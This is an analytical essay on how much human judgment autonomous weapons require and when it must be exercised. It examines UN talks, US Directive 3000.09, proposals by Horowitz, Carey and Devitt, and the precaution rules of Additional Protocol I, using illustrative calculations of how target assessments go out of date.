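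According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also said the group understood "specific group of targets" to mean targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified. If people name only a class and the system decides which objects belong to it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction, and both leave open how long a formation stays "specific" once its tanks scatter.

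### How governments read the wording

States adopted the report by consensus but did not agree on the timing of human control. Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the report's references to control and human judgment did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also understood the report to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised earlier. It thus explicitly endorsed instructions given in advance, though its reading does not bind other states.

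Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose its "specific forms and methods". A government could then treat a single order at launch as control, and other governments could not show that it had broken a common rule.

British policy addresses timing more directly. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean supervising a system in real time or controlling it by setting its operational parameters. A British commander could therefore comply without watching each strike, but the policy does not specify how narrow the parameters must be. Britain's delegate did not mention timing when welcoming the expert group's report in September 2026.

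NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also do not set when that judgment must be made. This wording suits an alliance whose members disagree, because it is compatible with both live approval and an order given an hour earlier.

### The decision of November 2026

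The expert group had recommended that the treaty's review conference decide what to do next. That conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop rules within two years. The mandate is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The parties did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

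The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia argued in September that existing law already applied and that there was no convincing case for new restrictions.

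Accounts differ on who was most responsible for the outcome. The Guardian's report, as Bot Mutiny relays it, emphasises Russian objections during an all-night session, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both American and Russian opposition. Either country could have blocked a treaty mandate alone, and either will be able to block any clause that fixes when a human must decide, so the new talks will probably produce flexible wording on timing or none at all. States that want a stricter rule could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel mines, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out.

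### Are the limits too vague?

The ICRC does not say how many minutes, square kilometres or strikes are too many, so an army could accept every limit the ICRC lists and still let a weapon search a whole province for twelve hours. The expert group's December draft is no more exact, using words such as "adequately" and "timely".

One answer is that no single number would suit both a ship's gun and a drone over farmland. The law of armed conflict already relies on general standards such as "feasible" and "excessive". The ICRC's limits also come with a test for setting the numbers, which is whether the commander can still vouch for every strike the weapon might make. That test would rule out the search of the province unless it were extraordinarily empty.

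Still, a standard that each army applies to itself is hard for outsiders to check, and treaties have set numerical limits before. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon that scatters smaller explosives only if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten of them and each is designed to detect and engage a single target object. Negotiators could similarly set maximum search times for different classes of weapon, though they would have to accept that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary.

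### Do they handicap the side that obeys them?

An army that kept to the ICRC's limits could not send an autonomous drone after infantry, or after soldiers in ordinary trucks. Its enemy might ignore the limits, or exploit them by parking tanks in villages. The ICRC acknowledges a related problem with mines, which is that military powers have been reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do.

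Defenders can reply that the limits apply only when the weapon itself selects the target. A drone pilot who sees soldiers climb into a truck may still attack it, subject to the ordinary laws of war. Similarly, the ban on anti-personnel mines did not cover anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC adds that bans work best before armies field a weapon, when nobody has to give up an advantage, and cites the ban on blinding lasers as an example.

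The reply is weakest where jamming makes piloted attacks impossible, which is where armies most want autonomy. There, an army that obeyed the limits would have to give up some lawful strikes, and its own soldiers might die as a result. Whether the limits are worth that depends on how many civilians and surrendering soldiers they would save, and the ICRC does not estimate either number. Its argument for acting early is also getting weaker as more armies develop offensive drones.

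### Does supervision depend on a radio link?

A person cannot stop a drone that no longer receives signals. If supervision were an absolute requirement, an enemy could disable a whole fleet by jamming its signals.

The ICRC avoids this result by requiring supervision where it is feasible and a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism where it is not. The expert group's December draft was more permissive, since its "and/or" would let an army choose self-destruction even when it could maintain a link. States applied the same idea in 1907, when they agreed that unanchored naval mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them.

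But a timer is a poor substitute for a supervisor. It guarantees when the danger will end, but it doesn't protect a bus that drives into the search area five minutes after launch. When the link fails, the other limits have to protect civilians on their own. They may be enough for a drone hunting radars on an uninhabited coast for 15 minutes. In the officer's valley, where people may be on the roads by seven, an army that expects jamming would have to send a different weapon or wait.

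## The case that a decision before launch is enough

Armed forces want autonomy so that they don't have to wait or send a different weapon. Horowitz argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical for the United States because it may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

People who would loosen the requirement disagree about how early the human decision can come. Some would accept a decision at launch, when an informed person releases a particular weapon on a particular mission. Others would accept an earlier one, when a commander sets general rules for a whole fleet.

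### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy already allows much of this. Since 2012, a Department of Defense directive has required that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

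The Department of Defense's 2023 definitions don't require a person to act at the moment of the strike. An autonomous weapon, once activated, needs no "further intervention by an operator". Even a semi-autonomous weapon's targets need only "have been selected by an operator", and the text sets no limit on how long before the strike.

The directive prohibits neither kind of weapon and mainly determines which ones need extra review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. They check, among other things, that people can exercise appropriate judgment given how the military plans to use the weapon, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

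Some weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles, if they target objects and not people;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

When the Pentagon announced the 2023 revision, it said the core of the policy had not changed (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). That is accurate for the timing of human judgment, but several surrounding rules did change.

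| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, not a type or general class of target |
| Supervised defences that skip senior review | Those defending crewed bases, or aboard crewed platforms | Also networked defences sited elsewhere, and defences for uncrewed vehicles |
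| Request to waive the review in an emergency | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, wrote in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the new definition of a target group was the most significant clarification, because it determines how much autonomy a weapon can have before it counts as autonomous. He also concluded from the new area limit that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. That is true, but the limits only have to match what the commander and operator intend, so a commander who intended a twelve-hour search of a province would satisfy them.

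The lost-link rule mattered most for drones. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous drone that lost its link was allowed to finish attacking a target an operator had already selected, but not to find another. The 2023 text omits this rule. The omission probably matters less than it seems to, because a drone designed to find new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and so normally needs senior review. Senior officials could also approve such a drone under the 2012 text, as an exception to the rule.

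The nearest rule in the current text requires a weapon to stop or obtain more input from an operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints. If jamming blocks that input, the weapon must stop. But a weapon that can stay within its constraints does not have to stop merely because it has lost contact.

A small change to the definition of "target selection" has attracted less attention. In 2012 the term meant determining that a target "is to be engaged", which describes a decision. In 2023 it became the "identification" of a target for engagement, which sounds more like a recognition task. The change may be accidental, but it makes selection slightly easier to describe as something software does.

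### Horowitz's argument

Horowitz, whose office produced the 2023 text of the directive, takes appropriate human judgment to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. He objects to the word "loop" because it suggests that someone oversees the weapon continuously, which is not true even of many ordinary guided missiles. He distinguishes a tactical loop, around the individual weapon, from an operational one, in which a person approves a mission and sends forces to carry it out. Officials who promise a human in the loop often blur the two. Horowitz thinks this does harm, because many people inside the Pentagon came to believe that the directive banned autonomous weapons and were slow to develop them. He wants officials to talk about human responsibility for the use of force instead.

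Horowitz is right that the text does not require a human in the loop, but that does not show that a decision before launch is always enough. "Appropriate levels" could mean approval of each strike in a crowded city but a single order at sea. He also needs to argue which situations require approval of each strike and which require only a single order, and his examples supply most of that argument.

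His easiest hypothetical is an air-to-air missile with a computer-vision seeker, fired where communications are down. Nobody can call it back, but a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has decided to launch, as with an AMRAAM today.

He described an older precedent in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Jordan Schneider. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar somewhere fires a missile that homes in on it. No one supervises the missile after launch, even though the radar might be on top of a school or hospital. Militaries have used such weapons since the 1980s. If that is acceptable, it would be odd to object to a missile only because it can recognise more of what its sensors detect.

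The **combat aircraft** is a harder case. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, that fly alongside a crewed fighter while its pilot oversees the use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander sends into a war zone to find enemy bombers and launch missiles at them by itself. In the missile example, an operator's decision to launch supplied what Horowitz calls tactical human judgment. Nobody makes that decision here, so the commander's authorisation of the mission must supply all the human judgment, and it may have to cover several attacks over a long patrol. Horowitz relies on prior testing to show that the software can identify the right aircraft. Identification is easier in the air because few objects there resemble a bomber, although airliners are an obvious exception.

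Horowitz considers the **autonomous tank** one of the hardest weapons to build and test, because it could meet such a variety of targets and circumstances on the ground. Unless AI advances substantially, he expects it to need a lot of human oversight and a narrow set of missions. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier autonomous weapons are to justify. He also finds it easier to imagine software accurately identifying ships or aircraft than judging whether a particular person is a combatant.

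The tank example shows that a decision before launch is enough only when the commander can predict the consequences. Sending the tank is the same act as sending the aircraft, so if that act were enough by itself, it would be enough for both. Horowitz adds oversight for the tank because testing could not establish well enough what it would do.

This puts Horowitz closer to the Red Cross than the usual labels suggest, because both care about what a person can know at the start. But the Red Cross wants the commander to be able to assess every strike the weapon might make, while Horowitz told Schneider that a weapon is ready when it works at least as well as existing ones.

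### How far the missile comparison stretches

In the same interview, Horowitz extended the comparison to a loitering munition. It flies to an area, uses software to check one image after another for a Russian tank, and attacks when the software identifies one. As with the missile, a trained person launches it and nobody can recall it.

However, the munition may examine far more objects than the missile does, and each one is a chance to make a mistake. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. A missile whose seeker sees a single civilian vehicle has a 0.1% chance of wrongly attacking it. A munition that passes 500 civilian vehicles before it reaches a tank has about a 39% chance of attacking one of them first, if the errors are independent:

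$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

The software is equally accurate in both cases. These figures are invented, and real errors would not be independent, since a program that mistakes one tractor for a tank will probably mistake the next one too. But for any error rate above zero, a person making an informed launch decision needs to know roughly how many civilian vehicles are in the area, as well as how accurately the software identifies them.

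A longer search or a wider area therefore matters mainly because the weapon passes more things it should not hit. Three hours over open ocean might bring it near two ships, while ten minutes over a town might bring it near hundreds of vehicles. So the comparison with a missile can hold for a long search in an empty place, as Horowitz's rule of thumb implies, but fail for a short one in a busy place.

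A more varied list of targets also weakens the comparison, because each class that a commander adds has its own lookalikes. Even a narrow class may not be specific enough. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, so recognising the model does not establish whose tank it is. It also does not establish whether the crew has abandoned the tank or is trying to surrender. A pilot who selects one aircraft after establishing that it is hostile has already answered at least the question of whose it is.

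The Pentagon also treats the two weapons differently, since the munition normally needs senior review and a missile fired at an aircraft the pilot selected does not. Horowitz may still be right that both involve human judgment, but the missile's record doesn't show that this judgment is good enough for the munition.

Horowitz and Schneider compare modern precision weapons with the bombing of the Second World War, when crews were lucky to land a bomb within miles of the target. This low baseline accounts for some of the comparison's appeal. An autonomous munition should be compared with the weapon an army would otherwise use. If a drone on a fibre-optic cable could reach the same tank, the munition has to do better than a pilot who is looking at the target and can turn the drone away. If jamming and distance leave only artillery, the munition may well cause less civilian harm. The case for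 a decision before launch is therefore strongest where communication links are poor and there are few civilians nearby.

Schneider also asked how much the legal safeguards are worth if political leaders ignore them. Horowitz replied that the problem would then be the Pentagon's failure to follow the law, not AI, and that it might be a reason not to sell the Pentagon anything at all. That is a fair answer, but it leaves out the number of people who have to decide, which makes some difference. Many operators have an opportunity to refuse an unlawful order if fifty strikes need fifty approvals, but only one officer does if that officer can release a swarm that carries out all fifty.

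### From control to command

The Pentagon has begun using the phrase "meaningful human command", which fits decisions made well before a strike. In March 2026 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) invited companies to demonstrate drone swarms. The invitation, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), applies the phrase to autonomous systems but does not define it.

Companies had to show at least four drones operating together in places where communications are poor or absent. The office wanted "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions, including "Find, Fix, Finish", military shorthand for locating a target, determining its exact position and attacking it. Under human-in-the-loop, the requirements listed "minimal operator intervention required for swarm control", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports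 that the solicitation for a second demonstration later drew a record 133 submissions.

The change from "control" to "command" matters because a weapon is under control if a person can affect what it does, but under command if someone with authority ordered the mission and is responsible for it. A swarm that has lost its radio link is under nobody's live control, but it can still be under someone's command. The office does not explain its choice of words. Horowitz says the United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, and "command" avoids that implication.

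People accept that a general can command a division without controlling every rifle. This works partly because soldiers interpret orders, notice when circumstances have changed, and can refuse plainly unlawful orders. A drone that only follows its instructions has none of those abilities, so its commander needs to work out more in advance.

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt argues that command can preserve responsibility without constant direct control. Devitt proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system. Devitt bases this on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment to give or withhold if they later become unable to decide.

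A commander would practise with the system in simulation, together with lawyers and technical experts. They would slow down operations that are too fast for people to follow and speed up ones too slow to hold anyone's attention. The commander would then sign a document that covers the authorised missions, the conditions the system needs, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. The system would keep records for later review. A commander who had done all this would be much better informed than one who only pressed "launch", but the phrase "meaningful human command" does not require this preparation.

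Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison also gives reason for caution. There is a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a subset of functions, and that it will not depart from what they authorised.

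Restricting the drone to a narrow task in a predictable place helps, because it leaves the commander less to foresee. But exact obedience to the directive becomes a danger if a convoy of refugees has entered the target area since the commander signed it. Devitt mentions that a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces at Goose Green in the Falklands War. The people on the ground could at least abandon that plan, whereas a drone that only follows its directive could not.

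In Swarm Forge, the weapon's settings may also change during a mission. DefenseScoop reports that the solicitation seeks "in-field learning" that can adjust confidence thresholds and target classifications. A confidence threshold is how sure the software must be before it treats an object as a target. If a commander approves a swarm that needs 95% confidence, and the threshold falls to 80% in flight, the swarm will attack some objects it would otherwise have left alone. The quoted requirements mention operator control over the recognition software but also call for behaviour that adapts to the environment, so it is unclear who or what would change the settings.

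An informed decision at launch cannot cover settings that nobody has chosen yet. Similar reasoning applies to whole weapons under the 2023 directive, which requires a new review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. For changes during a mission, a sensible minimum would be for the commander to limit in advance how far the settings can move.

### Carey's programs and maps

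Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, offers the most concrete plan for moving human judgment away from the strike. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he argues that approving each strike requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. A Ukrainian drone commander describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where movement is close to suicidal. Jamming is so common there that the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on to its target, hundreds of metres before impact.

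Carey calls the human-in-the-loop requirement "effectively dead", which goes further than that evidence supports. An operator who locks a drone onto a chosen vehicle has approved the strike, even if software flies the last few hundred metres. His argument applies better to drones that lose contact before anyone has picked a target, and to operators who receive more targets than they can meaningfully review.

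In place of approval for each strike, Carey would tie a weapon's permissions to how well it has performed in certification and to where and when it is flying. The plan works roughly as follows:

1. Experts certify each type of drone and rate how far a commander can trust it to carry out each program.
2. The commander selects a program, which specifies the classes of target the drone may attack, the rules for attacking them and its level of autonomy.
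3. The commander divides the battlefield into cells. Each cell gets a risk class, a maximum level of autonomy and an expiry time.
4. Someone loads the map into the drone before launch. The drone tracks its position with inertial navigation, which estimates location from the drone's own movements, and tracks time with an onboard clock. It can therefore apply the map without GPS or a radio link.
5. When the drone crosses a boundary, its permissions change. When a cell expires, the drone drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

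Captains of the Navy's Aegis warships already select programs this way, choosing among sets of rules for different threats without approving every interception. Carey adds the map because a small attack drone may pass over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy territory in one flight. A single program would be too dangerous for the village or too restrictive for the empty ground, and the operator could not change it by radio because jamming has cut the link.

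In the valley example from earlier, the commander might let a drone attack armoured vehicles by itself in the empty upper valley until half past six, require live approval over the village, and forbid attacks around the ridge where friendly troops are. A drone with no link could not fire as it crossed the village at ten past six. It could fire once it reached the upper valley, but only until half past six.

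This resembles the Red Cross's limits on time and place, and it has an advantage over a general order at launch because permission expires automatically. But the Red Cross would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether. Under Carey's plan, a drone with a high enough rating could choose its own targets even in a cell that contains a hospital, and the plan doesn't rule out people as targets. Protection in such a cell depends on the rating, and Carey accepts that certification will never be perfect.

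Carey points out that armies already use maps to restrict force. A kill box, for example, is a block of the battlefield that commanders open to attack for a set period. It is a useful precedent for drawing and timing cells, but less useful for what happens inside them, because a pilot who enters a kill box still has to look for a target and judge what it is. Carey's other precedent, the declared minefield, is less reassuring but closer to what happens inside a cell, because no person judges each target before a mine explodes.

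### Who notices when a map cell is wrong?

Navigation errors are the easier problem because engineers can at least measure them. Inertial estimates drift, so a drone's estimated position may be in the wrong cell. Carey would refuse to certify a drone for autonomous attacks in a cell where its position is too uncertain. Another option is to keep the drone away from the cell's edges. If the estimate might be wrong by 200 metres and the cell is a square kilometre, the drone is certain to be inside only when its estimated position is in the central 600 by 600 metres, which is 36% of the area. Enforcing the boundaries accurately would therefore make much of the space unusable.

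A cell with the wrong risk class is much harder to catch. Perhaps the reconnaissance missed a family sheltering in a barn, or an ambulance drove in ten minutes after the commander approved the map. Carey's automatic safeguards respond to a boundary or a clock, so neither error would trigger them. Staff at headquarters might learn about the ambulance, but they can't update the drone if jamming has cut the link. The drone's camera might detect the ambulance, but the map marks the area as free of civilians. Unless designers add a rule that suspends the drone's permission when it detects something that contradicts the map, the error may go unnoticed until an investigation.

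Short expiry times reduce this risk but require more frequent approvals. Suppose a kill zone runs along 10 kilometres of front and extends 25 kilometres beyond it. Divided into one-kilometre squares, it has 250 cells. If civilians enter each empty cell at random, once a day on average, there is about a 2% chance that someone enters a given cell during a half-hour window, so civilians will have entered around five of the 250 by the time the approvals expire. To renew every cell on time, a commander would have to approve one about every seven seconds.

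With six-hour windows, the commander would have nearly a minute and a half for each cell, but civilians would have entered about 55 of them. Near the Ukrainian front, where few civilians remain, they could enter far fewer cells. A commander could also approve a block of similar cells together, or share the work among several officers. If the reviewers fall behind, the cells expire and the drones lose their permission to attack, which is the right way for such a system to fail. Expiry also gives commanders a reason to choose longer windows.

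Carey answers that people can make the cells large enough to review deliberately. Larger cells contain more that can change, so they have the same drawback as a longer window. He would also welcome maps drafted by AI once it classifies cells better than people do, provided humans still decide. But an officer who approves a machine's map at seven seconds a cell is in much the same position as the operator who approves a machine's targets, whose approval Carey dismisses as "laundering the machine's judgment". A rushed approval of a cell also covers every strike in it until the time runs out, rather than the single bad strike that can follow from a rushed approval of a target.

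## Whether an earlier instruction covers a later strike

An officer who approves a map cell for attack or releases a drone makes a legal judgment about strikes that may come minutes or hours later, and the judgment may be wrong by then. Apart from some rules on mines, the law sets no limit on how long such a judgment stays valid, so whether it covers a later strike depends on the general rules on attacks. The main ones are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to wars between states.

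### What Additional Protocol I requires

Article 49 defines an attack as any act of "violence against the adversary", even a defensive one. A drone strike fits that definition, so it must satisfy the rules on attacks even if software picked the target. The article does not specify when an attack begins.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to limit civilian harm and do "everything feasible" to verify the target. A separate clause requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. This duty lasts until the attack ends, whereas the planning duties concern what people know when they decide.

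When states drafted the protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out the planning duties. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) takes the opposite view, which now dominates in state practice. The British military manual, for example, extends responsibility to anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack, including a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. This approach works well when an order passes through several people. A brigade commander can give a broad order on Monday because a gunner still has to check the target on Tuesday. With an autonomous weapon, the person who launches it may be the last one with any discretion.

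The protocol binds only the states that have joined it. Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not. Customary law still binds those six, and it develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), lawyers at the US Naval War College, wrote in *Out of the Loop* that most of the protocol's rules on attacks reflect custom. The ICRC identifies a customary rule matching each precaution in Article 57. The Pentagon's law of war manual also requires attackers to confirm that the person or object they are about to attack is the intended target. American officers therefore have much the same duties as British ones, although American lawyers have more room to dispute the details.

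### When the attack begins

Suppose an officer launches a drone at 6:00 and it dives on a vehicle at 8:40. If the attack began at launch, the planning ended then, and the main duty during the flight is to cancel the attack if something goes wrong. If the attack began only when the software selected the vehicle, the launch was merely preparation, and someone should still have been planning and deciding just before 8:40, but nobody was.

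The ICRC treats each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack, and holds that all of these attacks begin at activation. It argues that humans must make the legal assessments, and can do so only before activation because the weapon needs no human afterwards. It also points out that a 1996 protocol on mines applies several of the usual rules on attacks when someone lays the mine.

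The first argument is nearly circular, because it assumes that people can lawfully do all the assessing beforehand, which is the point in dispute. The precedent of mines is better, but states wrote that rule specifically for mines, so it is only an analogy for drones. The ICRC acknowledges that views diverge. Diego Mauri, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, holds that a weapon attacks only when it releases force against a selected target. Another scholar, Jonathan Kwik, attributes much of the disagreement over whether autonomous weapons are lawful to different ideas of what counts as one attack. Under the narrowest idea, that each firing is a separate attack, the law would nearly rule these weapons out.

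Whether several strikes count as one attack also affects proportionality. Several states, including the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its isolated parts. An officer who releases twenty drones might therefore want to justify one strike that kills many civilians by the advantage gained from the other nineteen. The ICRC accepts that attackers can consider strikes together when they serve a single objective, such as destroying the radars of one air defence network. Otherwise, each strike's expected advantage has to justify its expected harm. Twenty drones searching a valley for any armoured vehicle would probably have to meet this stricter test.

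### Can a commander finish the legal work at launch?

On the most permissive reading, a commander meets the planning duties if, at launch, they reasonably expect the weapon to strike only lawful targets, without excessive civilian harm, for as long as it is active. This reading starts from Schmitt and Thurnher's point that a fully autonomous system is "never entirely human-free", because somebody programs its parameters and an operator decides to use it in a particular place. The law judges attackers on what they could reasonably foresee when they decided, so it makes sense to judge the decision to launch. Marco Sassòli, a law professor quoted by Sari, similarly thinks planners can be far from the attack in time and place, provided they set the weapon's parameters and make sure it has the information it needs to apply them.

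The permissive reading fits how the law treats older weapons. Gunners do not break the law merely because they cannot recall a shell, even if a civilian runs into the road while it is in the air. But a shell lands within a minute or two, so a gunner has much less to foresee than a commander whose instruction is carried out hours later. A commander who expects refugees on the road by seven could not reasonably rely all morning on a dawn report that the road was empty. Even the permissive reading therefore limits how long an instruction remains valid.

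The ICRC also places the main assessment at launch, but it requires attackers to use up-to-date information and to keep collecting and analysing it until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It concludes that instructions issued in advance "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", because the duty to cancel an attack continues. In its example, a user activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably set it off. The ICRC considers this an indiscriminate attack, and it takes the same view of activating the weapon without knowing what else might set it off.

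The ICRC sometimes seems to require a guarantee, since it wants users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful. Article 57 is less strict. Sari recounts that the drafters considered requiring attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military, but settled on "everything feasible" after the United Kingdom and others objected that an absolute duty was unrealistic. The ICRC also limits the assessment to reasonably foreseeable changes, so its position differs from the permissive reading mainly in how hard a commander must look for possible changes and what the army must do after launch.

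### What "selecting" a target means

Sari disagrees with both readings and argues that nobody can finish verifying a target before the weapon has found one. This argument depends on what "selecting a target" means.

NATO's procedure for selecting targets in planned attacks is long. Staff find a possible target, build a file on it, test the intelligence and check whether the law allows an attack. A commander then approves a list of targets. The legal check may come days or weeks before the strike, but just before firing, the crew must still positively identify the target, which means establishing with reasonable certainty that what they are about to hit is the valid target in the file. Danish and Norwegian military manuals state explicitly that putting someone or something on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify, and that the army must keep reassessing the target until it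 attacks.

Armies are therefore used to relying on early instructions, but they add a late check of the particular target. Sari divides the duty to verify into four tasks:

1. gathering information about the possible target;
2. judging how reliable that information is;
3. deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target;
4. confirming that the particular person or object about to be struck is the one that the earlier work concerned.

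A commander can do much of this before launch, but cannot do the last task if the weapon will choose the object later. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not help anyone tell whether the shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The treaty supports this, since it requires verification of "the objectives to be attacked" and not of a category. A 2009 appeal judgment against Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, also supports it. The judges refused to infer whether attacks were lawful from the general character of the zones where they took place, and instead looked at who was targeted in specific incidents.

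If only humans may verify targets, and the last part of verification has to wait until after launch, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most states do. Sari therefore concludes that machines may do some of the verifying. Article 57 makes people responsible for verification but doesn't specify what instruments they can use. A weapon can give effect to the legal presumption that a doubtful target is civilian by holding fire when its confidence in a match is too low. But people must still do "everything feasible" to verify a target, so they have to take part if they could verify it with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. If their involvement would slow the attack so much that its military value disappeared, a sufficiently capable machine could do all the verifying.

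This makes Sari stricter than the ICRC about timing but more permissive about who does the checking. An instruction given at dawn does not by itself cover a strike at noon, but it might if the weapon also makes a good enough check at noon.

Sari's point about timing seems right for the valley, where the drones could find an armoured vehicle, a tractor or an ambulance. It has less force where the commander has ruled out everything except lawful targets. If an army has confirmed that an island contains no civilians and has closed every approach to it, the commander may not know which enemy vehicle the weapon will hit, but has little left to verify except whether the crew has surrendered. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and under those conditions its view that people can make the assessment at launch is much easier to defend.

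The quality of the machine's check depends on what it measures. The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar munition, compares each signal it detects with a library of hostile air defence radars and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. This is a relevant check at the last moment, because the signal comes from what makes the target lawful. An image-recognition weapon has a harder task, because it compares an object's appearance with features it has learned to associate with a type of vehicle. Sari notes that its reliability depends on how closely those features track what matters legally.

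Even an excellent check on the target does not cover its surroundings. The Harpy checks for a radar signal, which does not show whether a bus has stopped beside the antenna. Sari argues that proportionality, too, can be assessed only once the weapon has found a target, because nobody can weigh the harm from a strike without knowing where it will land. An army could send the weapon's sensor data to a person to judge, let software make the judgment, or program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Sending the data to a person is slow, and impossible when communications fail. Sari doubts that current AI can make the judgment. Programming the weapon to break off is the safest option, but it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness.

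Some parts of an instruction given at dawn therefore go out of date faster than others. The judgment that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets will still hold that afternoon, and the Harpy checks during flight whether a particular signal comes from such a radar. But the judgment that no civilians are nearby becomes less reliable from launch onward, and the Harpy cannot check it again.

### How fast an assessment ages

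A simple calculation illustrates this ageing. The figures are invented. Suppose a reconnaissance flight confirms that a search area contains no civilian vehicles, and that such vehicles then enter at random at an average rate of 0.2 an hour, or one every five hours. The chance that at least one has entered after *t* hours is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-0.2t}$$

The chance is about 3% after ten minutes, 18% after one hour and 70% after six hours. If the army doubles the search radius, the search area quadruples. If arrivals increase in proportion to the area, the rate rises to 0.8 an hour, and the chance after one hour is about 55%.

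That assumption may be too pessimistic, because vehicles that drive in from outside have to cross the edge, and doubling the radius only doubles the length of the edge. The table gives both versions.

| Search area | After 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radius | 3% | 18% | 70% |
| Double the radius, arrivals in proportion to the edge | 6% | 33% | 91% |
| Double the radius, arrivals in proportion to the area | 12% | 55% | 99% |

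These percentages measure how quickly the assessment goes out of date, not the chance of an unlawful strike. A vehicle that enters may leave again, or the weapon may correctly ignore it. If the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a target, and examines each arrival once, the chance that it selects a civilian vehicle during the six hours is only about 0.1%. A correct strike on a tank could also endanger a civilian car beside it, a risk the software's error rate doesn't include. A strike that kills civilians is not necessarily unlawful, since that depends on what the attackers could reasonably have expected.

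A commander who knows the arrival rate at dawn can calculate that civilians will probably enter the area during a six-hour search. The commander therefore has to assume civilians will be there and ask whether the weapon would spare them, whichever reading of the law they prefer. A commander willing to accept a 5% chance that the area is no longer empty could let the weapon search for about 15 minutes, or less than four minutes at the higher rate of 0.8 arrivals an hour.

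A second reconnaissance flight shortens the time in which a civilian vehicle could have entered unseen. If flights pass over every hour and find no vehicles, the chance that one has entered since the last flight never exceeds 18% at the original rate. But if a flight does find a vehicle, the information helps protect the people in it only if someone can stop or redirect the weapon.

### Does "feasible" include building a recall link?

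Under the law, a precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking account of military and humanitarian considerations. Cancelling or redirecting an attack is plainly feasible if the weapon has a working radio link and its operator learns that a bus has entered the search area, but not if the enemy has jammed the link.

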